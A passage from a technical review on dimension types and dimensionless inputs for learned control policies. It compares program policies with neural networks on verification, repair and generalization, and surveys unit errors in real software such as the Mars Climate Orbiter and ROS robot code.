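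In the second test, they tuned a race car controller in 50 trials on a model car 6 cm long with a mass of 43 g. They then used the same settings for a car 4 m long with a mass of 1,500 kg, on an enlarged track. The large car immediately drove close to the fastest racing line, although the tuning had used no data from that car.

Both tests were simulations, and the planner used the same equations as the simulator. The researchers also chose the second machine so that every dimensionless group matched. The 1,500 kg car is therefore a scaled-up model car, with its motor force and rolling resistance calculated to make the groups match. In the cartpole test, friction and gravity stayed fixed, so lengthening the pole from 0.8 m to 5 m required a cart 2.5 times as heavy. Designers can sometimes build a machine to such a specification, but operators usually have to work with the machine they have.

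Real machines of different sizes are seldom similar. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots, gives one reason. Scaling a robot by c in every direction multiplies its mass by c³ and the torque it needs to hold itself up, which is proportional to mass times height, by c⁴. The maximum torque of a standard motor is proportional to the motor's volume, so it grows only by c³. A robot twice as tall therefore has half as much torque relative to what it needs. If the 2 m pendulum and its motor were both scaled by four, the ratio of the torque limit to mgl would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the theorem would no longer apply.

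The same difficulty has come up in physical tests. Pascoa and colleagues describe a 2021 study that tuned a controller on a small remote-controlled car and moved it to a simulated full-size one. The transfer mostly worked, but the controller needed further tuning, which they attribute to parameters of the small car that the experimenters could not match exactly.

### Learning physical relations

The clearest numbers come from work on predicting physical systems rather than controlling them. Villar and colleagues first tried to recover the formula for the energy of a weight swinging on a spring. The candidate terms were products of powers of the inputs. With exponents up to two and a few other restrictions, there are 187,500 candidates, but only 286 are dimensionless. A regression on those 286 found the exact formula, in one version from 128 examples.

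The full set was too large to test, so they tested the 286 terms plus 500 random terms with dimensions. Both versions of the regression then failed to find the formula. In the version with 128 examples, the extra terms plausibly made the right ones too hard to pick out. The other version had 8,192 noise-free examples for 786 terms, which is enough to determine the answer in exact arithmetic, so limited numerical precision probably caused that failure.

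The second experiment used a neural network to predict the motion of two connected masses on springs. One version received ordinary inputs and the other dimensionless ones. Both had 32 inputs and the same number of adjustable weights, and both were trained on the same 30,000 examples.

| Test data | Error, ordinary inputs | Error, dimensionless inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same ranges as in training | 0.0055 | 0.0061 |
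| All quantities involving mass multiplied by 3 to 7 | 0.3669 | 0.0089 |
| Masses, spring constants and lengths from 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 2 | 0.1885 | 0.0435 |

On familiar data the dimensionless version had no advantage, and the small difference is well within the variation between runs. Its good result in the second row is weak evidence of generalization, because the test is close to a change of units. Each test case multiplies the masses, spring constants and momenta by the same factor, as switching from kilograms to a smaller unit would, so the dimensionless inputs stay exactly the same. The error rises from 0.0061 to 0.0089 only because the error measure adds squared positions to squared momenta, which a dimension checker would not allow.

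The third row is the real test of generalization, because the ratios also leave the training range. The dimensionless network's error there is less than a quarter of the ordinary network's, but about seven times its own error on data like its training data. Dimensionless inputs remove differences in scale, but the network still has to extrapolate to new ratios.

In a third experiment, on vegetation in dry regions, dimensionless inputs cut the mean squared error of a simple regression from 26.3 to 12.6, even within the training range. Villar and colleagues treated the volume of water and horizontal distance as independent dimensions, although a liter is a unit of cubed length, because the two never convert into each other in this model. Each extra independent dimension reduces the number of dimensionless groups, so a finer system of labels restricts the learner more. The decision to separate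 them depends on knowledge of the system, much like the decision to give torque and energy different types.

Dimensionless groups can lose information about signs even when nothing is squared. *Symmetry Slippage in Equivariant ML* (2026) shows that dimensionless features made from whole-number powers stay the same when a base unit changes sign, although no real change of units reverses a sign. Suppose a policy has to decide which of two cars has the greater rightward velocity. The answer doesn't depend on the units. It is the first car when the velocities are 3 and 2 m/s and the second when they are −3 and −2 m/s, but the ratio of the velocities is 1.5 in both cases. Passing the signs as separate inputs would solve this problem.

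Engineers have since built units equivariance into surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow simulations. *Dimensionally consistent surrogate modelling through dimensional analysis and harmonic expansions* (2026) is one example.

### Finding the groups in data

All these methods need someone to declare the dimensions and choose the groups. Other researchers try to get one or both from measurements. In *The Algebra of Units*, Valorani (2026) recovers dimensionless groups without any declared units. The braking rule can illustrate the idea. In each of these cases, a vehicle whose brakes act at once only just stops in time:

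| Speed v | Deceleration a | Distance d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 40 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 |

We look for exponents that give v^p · a^q · d^r the same value in every row. Between the first and second rows, v doubles and d quadruples, so p + 2r = 0. Between the first and third, all three double, so p + q + r = 0. The simplest solution is p = 2, q = −1 and r = −1, which gives v²/(ad). We don't need to know that v is a speed to do this calculation. If a vehicle has a hidden 1 s delay, no whole-number exponents fit its braking distances, so the calculation can also reveal a missing input.

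Valorani applied a general version, which uses logarithms and a standard matrix decomposition, to 16,000 simulated measurements of a compressor. The method recovered the three dimensionless groups that engineers use, including the Mach number, once he named rotational speed and diameter as the reference quantities. A formula fitted to those groups predicted the compressor's performance with an average error of 0.005%.

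The method needs measurements sorted by operating condition, which Valorani defines as fixed values of all the groups. He generated the data by choosing those values and then calculating 40 measurements from each set, so the data were already sorted by the quantities the method was supposed to find. In the braking example, we could sort by outcome because there is only one group. With several groups, an experimenter would need another way to recognize the same condition at a different scale. The data also contained no noise, and Valorani lists the effect of noise as an open question.

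Other methods start from known dimensions and use data to decide which dimensionless groups matter. *Dimensionless learning based on information* (Yuan and Lozano-Durán, 2025) ranks groups by how much information they share with the quantity to be predicted. The ranking doesn't depend on a particular type of model, and the method gives a lower limit on the error of any model that uses those groups. This limit could help check a policy's inputs. If it stays high with every available group included, either an input is missing or the process is partly random, and a larger network won't help.

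The newest system also automates the labeling. In *AI Buckingham*, Cheng, Zhang and He (2026) use a language model to read a plain description of a problem and assign dimensions to each quantity. The program compares these assignments with a reference list of 247 physical quantities and returns any conflict to the model for revision. This check should catch the error in Charvet and colleagues' pendulum, where a torque was labeled as a force, if the model correctly identifies the action as a torque. But if the model misidentifies the quantity in a column of data, the program may retrieve the wrong entry and confirm the mistake.

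Cheng and colleagues tested the method on ten physical systems, none of them a control policy. It recovered several well-known results, such as the Rayleigh number for heat convection. For a generator that drives a conducting fluid through a magnetic field, the method dropped the magnetic field from the formula because the field had almost no effect in the 483 simulations. That is reasonable for summarizing those data, but it would be risky for a policy, because a quantity that hardly matters during training, such as a brake delay at very high speeds, can matter a great deal later.

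Policies also tend to have more inputs than these methods can handle. According to *A Tutorial on Dimensionless Learning* (2025), most implementations find only one or two dimensionless groups, while many applications need four or more. HalfCheetah has 17 observations, not counting its context.

### Transfer without oversight

These studies measure reward, lap times and prediction errors. None of them had people inspect a policy, predict what it would do or correct it. They show that transfer is predictable between similar machines, which helps an overseer who already understands the original policy. The published HalfCheetah network is no easier to read inside the wrapper. The wrapper adds a few factors that a person can check, such as the 2 and the 8 for the pendulum, but it doesn't explain why the network outputs a particular torque.

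Every wrapped copy calls the original policy, so a correction to the original takes effect on all the machines at once. This saves work if the correction is right, but a bad correction also affects every machine.

An overseer could use dimensionless groups more directly, as a warning that a policy has been moved to an unsuitable machine. Pascoa and colleagues define a distance between two contexts from the differences in their dimensionless values, and Kir Hromatko and colleagues suggest using such a distance to estimate whether a controller will work on a new system. But machines at the same distance may not be equally suitable. For the original pendulum, the ratio of the torque limit to mgl is 0.4. If the 2 kg, 8 m pendulum has a motor limited to 8 N·m, the ratio is 0.05, and with a limit of 120 N·m it is 0.75. Both are 0.35 away from the original. The stronger motor causes no problem,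 but the weaker one can deliver only an eighth of the torque that the scaled policy may request.

An overseer therefore needs to know which dimensionless group has changed and in which direction. An experiment could test whether this information helps by asking engineers to predict which machines a policy will fail on, with and without the dimensionless values.

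## Program policies and neural networks compared on verification, repair and performance

Holtz and colleagues' soccer results suggest that most of the gain over a network came from writing the policy as a program, and a smaller part from the dimension rules. Many other systems learn program policies without dimension types, so their results help separate the two effects.

### Copying a network into a program

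A small change to a program can ruin its behavior, so it is hard to find a good program using reward alone. In 2018, two research groups avoided this problem by first training a neural network and then using it as a teacher for the program.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, call their method VIPER. It turns the network into a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no questions that each compare one input with a threshold. It works as follows:

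1. The network controls the system, and VIPER records each situation and the network's action.
2. VIPER fits a tree to these examples.
3. The tree controls the system, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the tree reaches.
4. VIPER adds these examples to the others and fits a new tree. After many rounds (80 for the video game Pong), it keeps the best one.

The third step is necessary because the tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't, which lead to situations that never occur in the network's own runs.

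VIPER also concentrates on situations where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. It weights each example by the future reward the network predicts for its best action, minus the reward it predicts for its worst. Suppose a braking network predicts a reward of 100 for braking near an obstacle and 0 for carrying on. On an empty road, it predicts 100 for carrying on and 98 for braking. The weights are 100 and 2, so VIPER draws the obstacle example 50 times as often. A tree of 769 nodes trained with this weighting played Pong perfectly, while the smallest perfect tree trained without it had 7,967 nodes.

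A dimension checker would accept any tree of this kind, because each question compares a single measurement with a constant of the same dimension. But such a tree can't compute v²/(2a), so it must approximate the braking boundary with a staircase. At a constant deceleration of 5 m/s² and speeds up to 30 m/s, the correct braking distance rises from 0 to 90 m. A tree that never brakes late and is never more than 5 m early needs 18 steps, and more if the deceleration also varies. This is one reason trees grow large. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

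*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) searches for formulas as well as thresholds. A person first writes a sketch, an outline of the kind of program to look for. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allows a program to switch between PID controllers, which are standard in engineering and correct an error in proportion to its current size, its recent sum and its latest change. The search tries variations of a program, adjusts their numbers and keeps whichever best imitates the network. Like VIPER, it adds situations that the program runs into to the set used for this comparison.

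One learned program controls the accelerator. If the car is within 0.001 of the middle of the track, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44, and otherwise for 0.40. It adds 3.97 times the current error, 0.01 times the sum of the last five errors, and 48.79 times the latest drop in engine speed. The code makes it easy to see that the program uses only two of the 29 available sensors, which would be hard to establish for a network. Dimension types would add little here because the engine speed is already scaled to between 0 and 1.

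The person's contribution is large. Without the sketch, the search failed to find a program that could complete a lap within twelve hours.

### Proving that a policy never loses

Bastani and colleagues proved a property of a whole policy for a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to hit a bouncing ball. They proved that the paddle never misses if the ball starts in the top half of the screen. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high. The policy is a tree of 31 nodes that receives five numbers: the ball's position and velocity in two directions, and the paddle's position.

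A game can last forever, so the proof works one bounce at a time. The ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to go down the screen and back up. If every ball that starts in the top half returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies to the next bounce, and the paddle never misses.

Within each branch of the tree, the next positions of the ball and paddle are linear functions of the current ones, so the researchers wrote 40 steps of play as linear conditions joined by "and" and "or". They then used Z3, a constraint solver, to search for a starting situation from which the ball does not return. If none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many starting positions and velocities.

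Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The researchers saw that the decision tree was choosing a clearly bad action in that region, so they added one node at the top to choose a safer one. Z3 then proved that the repaired policy never loses. Each Z3 run took just under 5 seconds.

The faulty tree had earned a perfect score in 50 test games, so testing had missed the error. The original network did not fail in this situation, although the researchers couldn't tell whether it failed in others. A proof about the tree therefore doesn't apply to the network it was copied from, and copying can introduce new faults. A dimension check would not have caught this fault, since every comparison in the tree was dimensionally valid.

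Proofs of this kind also need equations for how the system moves. Bastani and colleagues had none for the real Atari version of Pong, so they could not prove that the 769-node tree wins. For a cart balancing a pole, they proved safety for only the first ten time steps, using a linear approximation of the motion.

How useful a proof is also depends on the property chosen. Verma and colleagues proved that if engine speed changes by less than 0.006 in total over six readings, the accelerator command changes by less than 0.49, which rules out sudden jumps. They also proved that the command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03, but this is of little use because the simulator already limits commands to a much narrower range.

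### Verifying the network itself

In 2018, verifying a neural network was much slower than verifying a decision tree. Bastani and colleagues measured how far they could change a Pong situation before the policy changed its action. This took under 2.9 seconds per situation for the tree. For a comparable network, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Verma and colleagues did not try to verify their racing network, which had three layers of 600 units, because Reluplex's developers had tested it only on networks up to 300 units wide.

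The Pong test has a flaw that a dimension checker would have caught. It allows every input to change by the same number, although the inputs include positions, velocities and an acceleration. If someone measured time in different units, the test would allow different changes and could give a different result.

Neural networks are hard to verify because they contain non-linear functions. Over a range of inputs, a rectifier may pass its input through or replace it with zero, so a network with 32 rectifiers can have up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of these cases. Modern verifiers first calculate the range of values that can reach each rectifier, and consider both cases only if that range includes positive and negative numbers. According to its developers, α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024, can handle image networks with millions of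 weights. However, such tests usually check a narrow property, such as whether an image keeps its label after small changes. The Pong proof, by contrast, covered 40 steps of play from every starting situation in half the screen.

Size is still an obstacle to verifying even small control networks. For each of several control tasks, Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random questions, such as whether a lunar lander close to the ground could ever fire its engine downward. Verification time grew roughly exponentially with network size. They did not time their decision trees, because trees need different software and the times would not be comparable. The 2018 comparison of Z3-style methods with Reluplex has the same problem, although software alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 3 seconds and more than an hour.

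### Repairing and editing a network

Engineers can now also repair a neural network with a guarantee that it gives the correct output for every input on a chosen list. The method in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) looks for the smallest change to one layer's weights that makes all of those outputs correct. It uses a copy of the old weights to decide which rectifiers are active, so the outputs depend linearly on the new weights. Standard software can then find the smallest change or report that no change to that layer works.

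An engineer could use this method to make a network brake at 20 m/s with an obstacle 39 m ahead. The method can also correct a whole region of inputs, such as every combination of a speed from 15 to 20 m/s and a distance up to 20 m. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested it on regions with one or two dimensions, and the computation grows quickly with more dimensions. The guarantee covers only the listed inputs or regions, so the repair may also change decisions elsewhere. An engineer can calculate which other decisions a new value of *a* will change in the braking program, but has to test the repaired network to find out which of its other decisions changed.

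Editing methods for language models face a similar problem on a larger scale. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes how to change a single fact by adjusting the weights of one layer. A few such edits can work well, but *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports that after many edits in a row, the model gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then failed abruptly.

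The claim that only programs allow correction is too strong, because a network can also be repaired. The program's advantage is that a person can see how much of the policy's behavior a repair changes. That advantage shrinks as the program grows, and it may be small in a tree of 9,757 nodes.

### Scores by task

Programs match networks on some tasks and fall well behind on others. *DiPRL* compares a network trained with a standard method, a VIPER tree copied from that network, and a program that learns from reward without a teacher. These are average rewards over three training runs, and higher is better:

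| Task | Network | Copied tree | DiPRL program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −63 | −68 | −80 |
| Mountain Car | −99 | −97 | −111 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Lunar Lander | 283 | 164 | 260 |
| HalfCheetah with hurdles | −780 | −1,107 | 724 |
| Ant in a cross-shaped maze | −657 | −997 | 220 |

The program does slightly worse than the network on most of the simple tasks and much better on the last two. The last two results are weak evidence about programs in general, because the standard training method is known to do badly on those tasks. A better-trained network might match the program.

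The CartPole program is a single condition that pushes the cart left if −0.16 − 0.31 · position − 2.1 · velocity − 6.6 · angle − 2.3 · angular velocity is above zero, and right otherwise. It earns the maximum score, but like the Mountain Car program quoted earlier, it adds terms with different dimensions.

Because the program's numbers have no units, changing a sensor can make it push the cart the wrong way. If the cart is half a meter left of center, the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right, and both are still, the sum is −0.16 + 0.155 − 0.33, or about −0.34. The program correctly pushes right, under the pole. If a new sensor reports the position in centimeters, the position term becomes 15.5, the sum becomes about 15, and the program pushes left. The code is short and readable, but it contains no warning for the person who changes the sensor.

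Programs can also lose performance in the last step of training. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles* (Qiu and Zhu, 2022) introduced a method that trains a weighted mixture of many programs and then keeps only the most likely one. In DiPRL's tests, dropping the other programs cut the reward in the Ant maze from 363 to −506, and further training raised it only to −224. DiPRL avoids most of this loss by pushing the mixture toward a single program during training, but its final program still earned less than the earlier method's mixture, which had earned 363.

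A readable program can drive a race car more slowly than a neural network does. On the easier training track, Verma and colleagues' program took 61.6 seconds per lap and the network took 54.3. On the harder one, the program took 2 minutes 39 seconds and the network took 1 minute 50 seconds.

Kohler and colleagues compared about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear rules and neural networks with few units. The small networks did best on the classic control tasks, while trees did best on Atari games. Some of the small policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, and HalfCheetah, which has 17, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. The small networks failed on Seaquest too, so the cause may be the size of the policies rather than the use of programs instead of networks.

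Length limits programs in other ways. *Program Machine Policy* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier methods for a grid-world robot produced programs of fewer than 120 symbols for tasks of fewer than 400 steps. Its own method handles longer tasks by learning several short programs and a rule for switching between them. *Scheduling That Speaks* notes that deeper programs can perform better but that large ones are hard for people to understand, and it limits its programs to a depth of four.

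None of these programs works directly from a camera image. VIPER's Pong tree receives seven numbers that other software has extracted from the screen, Kohler and colleagues use a version of Atari that lists the objects, and Verma and colleagues leave images to future work. On a real robot, the software that finds the objects is usually a neural network. Any proof about the program or dimension check on it then holds only if that network outputs the correct positions.

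### Generalization with equal inputs

A common argument for programs is that they work better than networks in situations that weren't part of their training. In Verma and colleagues' experiment, the racing program finished every new track, while the network crashed on all of them.

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the network crashed because it had learned to drive too fast, so they trained new networks with half the reward for speed. The table gives lap times and, in brackets, the share of networks that could finish each new track.

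| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The cautious networks generalized well, and those trained on Aalborg were also faster than the program on every track. However, these figures include only the networks that learned to complete their training track, 13 of 30 for G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 for Aalborg. The comparison shows that a network can generalize on this task, but not that it does so reliably.

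Rajabpour and colleagues also tested a robot in a grid world. In earlier work, programs could see only the cells next to the robot, while one of the networks saw the whole grid. Programs that worked on a small grid often worked on a 100 by 100 grid too, but that network failed on the larger grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same narrow view as the program, plus the robot's last action so that it could tell, for example, whether the robot was going up or down a staircase. On the large grid, this network scored 1.00 on four of five tasks and 0.04 on the fifth. The programs scored 1.00, 1.00, 0.21, 0.45 and 0.

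These results weaken the case for programs as such, and they fit the finding that dimensionless inputs helped ordinary networks on new data too. In both cases, a person removed information that the learner might otherwise have misused. A program with few inputs gets this benefit automatically, and a network gets it if someone chooses its inputs carefully.

On a third task, getting out of a parking space, neither the programs nor the networks did well. Two of 30 programs succeeded from all 100 test positions, and none of 15 networks did. But the average success rate over all positions was 16% for the programs and 18% for the networks.

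Programs should have an advantage when a task needs an algorithm that networks struggle to learn. Rajabpour and colleagues built a maze with so few walls that a robot can't reach the exit by following them. A language model wrote a program that solved mazes of any size using breadth-first search, which keeps a list of places to explore. A recurrent network solved about 10%. This comparison is only a demonstration, because it includes a single run of the program search and because breadth-first search assumes that the robot can jump between distant places on its list.

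### Programs that learn their own concepts

Most program policies depend on people to supply their vocabulary, such as a test for whether a robot is holding a block. *Abstraction Refinement-Guided Program Synthesis for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboScribe, which learns these tests itself.

RoboScribe starts by training one neural controller for the whole task, such as putting a block in a target position. If the controller fails, RoboScribe compares the situations in its failed attempts with those in successful demonstrations and looks for a condition that separates them, such as the gripper being close to the block. That condition becomes an intermediate goal, and RoboScribe trains a separate controller to reach it. The process repeats until the task succeeds, which took between two and six rounds on average. If the same goals recur for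 several blocks, RoboScribe turns them into a loop.

In the simplest task, ten demonstrations were enough for a success rate of 99.8%. The loops also let a program handle more objects than it was trained on, but less reliably as the number grew. After learning to stack four blocks, RoboScribe succeeded 55% of the time with five and 15% with six. A network trained on gradually taller towers succeeded less than 5% of the time with the extra blocks, although it did slightly better than RoboScribe at the height it had trained on.

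In a further test, which resembles a repair, Cui and colleagues rearranged the targets so that the robot had to push three blocks in the right order. RoboScribe used new demonstrations to change only the condition that chooses the next block, and succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for a network that they trained further on the new arrangement. The gap is small, but a reviewer of the program has only one changed condition to read.

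The rest of the policy is harder to review, because the controllers that move the arm are neural networks. Qiu and Zhu's maze program has the same structure. Its three readable branches mix four skills, for walking up, down, left and right, and each skill is a network, so a person can follow how the program chooses the robot's route but not how the robot walks.

RoboScribe's language has types for objects, such as block, handle and mug, but none for dimensions. The conditions that Cui and colleagues print are still dimensionally consistent. One requires the block to be within a set distance of its target, the gripper to be within a set distance of the block, and the angle between two directions to be below a threshold. But the grammar allows a condition that subtracts an angle from a distance. A dimension rule would remove such conditions from the search, as one did for Holtz and colleagues,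 but nobody has tested whether it would improve RoboScribe's programs.

### People who read models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiments on whether people benefit from a readable model. Across the experiments, 3,800 participants saw details of New York apartments and a model's price estimates, then gave their own. Some participants could see the model's formula and others couldn't, and the model used either two or eight features. The model's estimates were otherwise the same.

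People who saw the formula with two features were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they did not follow its good estimates any more closely. When the model made a large mistake, for example on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting it. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them from the unusual apartment.

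This result shows that someone can understand a model better and still catch fewer of its errors. That is a serious problem for the argument that readable policies are easier to oversee, because a formula with two features is about as readable as a model can be. The study used apartment prices rather than control policies, and its participants were not engineers, so the effect may be different for someone who debugs robots professionally.

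*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) also found mixed effects, this time with an actual policy. People worked with an AI partner in Minecraft. Information about the partner's policy helped beginners but made experts perform worse, apparently because it distracted them from the task. An engineer who reviews a policy before anyone uses it has more time, so the distraction should matter less.

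Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) wrote in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* that nobody had systematically evaluated whether program policies are interpretable. DiPRL's developers leave user studies to future work and warn that readers may trust a policy too much because its code is easy to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that nobody can work through a deep VIPER tree by hand, even though each of its decisions has an exact explanation.

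Older user studies reviewed by Kohler and colleagues found that people understand decision trees more easily than models with equations. That may count against dimension types, which help mainly when a policy contains formulas. A reader might find 18 thresholds easier to follow than v²/(2a), at least for a single decision, even though the formula is shorter and exact.

Bashir and colleagues propose an inexpensive substitute for human readers. One language model explains a program in plain words, and another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation. The program scores high if the rebuilt version is close to the original. In tests with a strategy game, deliberately obscured versions of programs scored lower than the originals. The score measures how easy a program is to describe, not whether a reader would notice that it is wrong.

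### Changing only the types

None of these studies varies the types while keeping the program the same. Verma and colleagues' language has a type system that would reject, for example, a request for the seventh reading from a record of six, but they never test the method without it. Holtz and colleagues removed the dimension rule, but their search then returned different programs, and they didn't have anyone read them.

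The braking rule would be enough for a first experiment. Some engineers would get the plain code, others the same code with dimension labels, and others the labels and the checker's report. Some copies of the code would lack the square on the speed, and others would have a 4 in place of the 2. The report would point to the line with the missing square, so it should help engineers find that error even if the labels alone don't. The copies with the 4 would pass the check, and engineers who saw a clean report might be less likely to notice that the vehicle brakes 20 m too late.

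## Unit errors in real software and the cost of annotation

Dimension checks are worth having only if programmers make the mistakes they catch, and if those mistakes do enough harm to justify the work of declaring the labels. As McKeever noted, nobody has a reliable figure for how common such mistakes are. Audits of robot, drone and weather code give partial answers, and one experiment measured how well people assign units.

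### The Mars Climate Orbiter

The best-known unit error led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. The spacecraft left Earth in December 1998 and fired small thrusters on the way to Mars to slow its internal flywheels. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a program on the ground recorded the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) in pound-seconds, but the specification required newton-seconds, which the navigation software assumed. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor. They had aimed for the spacecraft to pass 226 km above Mars, but it came within about 57 km, and it could not survive below 80 km.

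Pound-seconds and newton-seconds are both units of impulse, so a check on dimensions alone would have passed the file. A unit checker could have caught the error in the ground program if someone had declared the thruster data in pound-seconds and the output in newton-seconds. It could not have caught the error in the navigation software, because the file contained only bare numbers, with no types attached.

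Other safeguards were missing besides types. The investigators list eight contributing causes in addition to the units error. In April 1999, within about a week of first using the files, the navigators could see that something was wrong with them, but they reported it by email instead of through the formal procedure. The spacecraft was also sending its own figures for the same firings, in the correct units, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. Comparing the two sets of figures early on might have exposed the error.

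### Robot code

One famous accident is no evidence of how common unit errors are. Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017), in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, looked for them in C++ programs that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of shared robot software. Their tool, Phriky, needs no annotations because ROS programs exchange data in standard message formats with known units. The forward speed in an odometry message, for example, is in meters per second. Ore and colleagues spent three to four days listing 246 such quantities by hand. Phriky then works as follows:

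1. It gives each variable that comes from a standard message the unit on the list.
2. It works out the units of products, quotients and roots, and carries them along when the program assigns one variable to another.
3. It reports any sum or comparison of different units, and any variable that receives two different units.

Many variables and all constants are missing from the list. Phriky marks a report as low confidence if it depends on one of these unknowns. In the braking rule, v and d could come from standard messages while a is a setting in the robot's own code. The left side, v\*v / (2\*a), then has the unit m²/s² times an unknown, and the right side is in meters. Under Phriky's rules, this comparison gets a low-confidence report even though the braking rule is correct. If the unit of a were known, both sides would be in meters and there would be no report.

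Ore and colleagues ran Phriky on 213 open-source systems with 934,124 lines of code and found inconsistencies in 11% of the systems. They then read the code behind each reported inconsistency and judged whether the report was correct.

| Report | High confidence: right, wrong | Low confidence: right, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variable with two different units | 33, 6 | 55, 83 |
| Sum of different units | 5, 0 | 9, 20 |
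| Comparison of different units | 2, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Total | 40, 6 | 64, 107 |

Of Phriky's reports, 13% of the high-confidence ones and 63% of the low-confidence ones were false alarms. Constants caused some of these false alarms. In the code for one small drone, the number 10000 converts a time into a thrust command, and Phriky could not infer the unit the programmer intended. The dimensional constants in learned policies would cause the same problem.

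The figure of 11% probably overstates the problem. Most of the correct reports concern a variable with two units, which can happen when a programmer reuses a temporary variable or stores a quantity in a message field meant for a different one. This is poor style, but the program may still work. Only 16 correct reports, or about one per 58,000 lines, concern adding or comparing quantities with different units. But Phriky may also have missed many errors. Ore and colleagues could not estimate how many, because nobody knows the true number in those systems.

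Some of the errors were certainly real. One program added meters to square meters when it calculated the distance to a goal, and its developers fixed it as soon as Ore and colleagues asked about it. Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018), in *phys*, give an example of the same kind of mistake:

```
err_d = sqrt(err_x * err_x + err_y + err_y)
```

The last plus sign should be a multiplication sign. With errors of 3 m and 4 m, the program returns about 4.1 instead of 5, which a tester might not notice. With errors of 3 m and −5 m, it tries to take the square root of −1. Phys, which Kate and colleagues built as a successor to Phriky, treats the link between a variable's name and its unit as a probability, so it can also use inconclusive evidence.

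Ore and colleagues showed eight of the inconsistencies to ten robotics researchers from six laboratories and asked whether each was a problem. The answers were 56% yes, 34% maybe and 10% no. Seven of the ten considered adding forces to torques a problem, but only two said the same about storing a quantity in the wrong kind of field. One respondent objected that the tool would get stuck on hacks that work. Another pointed out that a piece of code was fine if a radius was exactly 1. That radius is a hidden constant of the kind Bridgman worried about, and the code will fail on a robot with a different radius, so a warning is useful even though the program currently works.

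### Drone firmware and the missing total

The closest thing to an error rate comes from drone firmware, the built-in software that flies a drone. In studies cited by *SA4U* (2022), unit errors made up more than 10% of the bugs in this firmware, and more than 30% of those errors caused crashes. The paper describes a tool that works out the units of variables from simulated flights and from the definitions of the messages that drones exchange. The tool found 14 previously undetected errors in ArduPilot and PX4, two popular open-source autopilots.

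The 14 unit errors found in two large programs had survived years of use, while the estimate that unit errors make up 10% of all bugs is presumably based on bugs that developers had already found. This difference may explain why 14 seems few by comparison. A mix-up of meters and centimeters changes a number by a factor of 100, and someone often notices that on the first test flight. Audits of released code therefore undercount the unit errors that programmers make, and a newly synthesized policy that nobody has tested could contain more of them.

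The 10% figure doesn't apply to learned policies, though. Units get mixed up when firmware reconciles many sensors and message formats, whereas the soccer policies of Holtz and colleagues receive positions and velocities that other software has already prepared. Policies also fail in ways that a list of firmware bugs might not include, as Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree did.

To measure what share of policy faults a checker rejects, someone would have to collect all the known faults in a set of policies and run the checker on them. The robot audit can't provide that share because Ore and colleagues didn't list the other bugs in the 213 systems. They also didn't run the robots to see what the inconsistencies did, so their count doesn't measure harm.

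### An inverted factor in a weather model

Danish, Orchard and Rice (2024), in *Incremental units-of-measure verification*, audited part of the Weather Research and Forecasting model, a Fortran program of over half a million lines. They wrote the paper in 2018. Their checker extends a tool called CamFort and reads units from comments, so other Fortran software can ignore them. They added 71 annotations to code totaling about 900 lines and found three things:

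- In a file on sulfur dioxide, an equation converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶. The result was too small by a factor of 10¹².
- In an ocean model, some intermediate values for wind speed had contradictory units. Danish and colleagues reported this to the developers.
- In a file on water vapor, an equation mixed a change in kelvins with a change in degrees Celsius. This was harmless, because a change of one degree is the same size on both scales.

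One clear error in 900 lines is a much higher rate than in the robot code. But Danish and colleagues chose files whose comments already described many of the units, and three findings are too few to estimate a rate for the other files.

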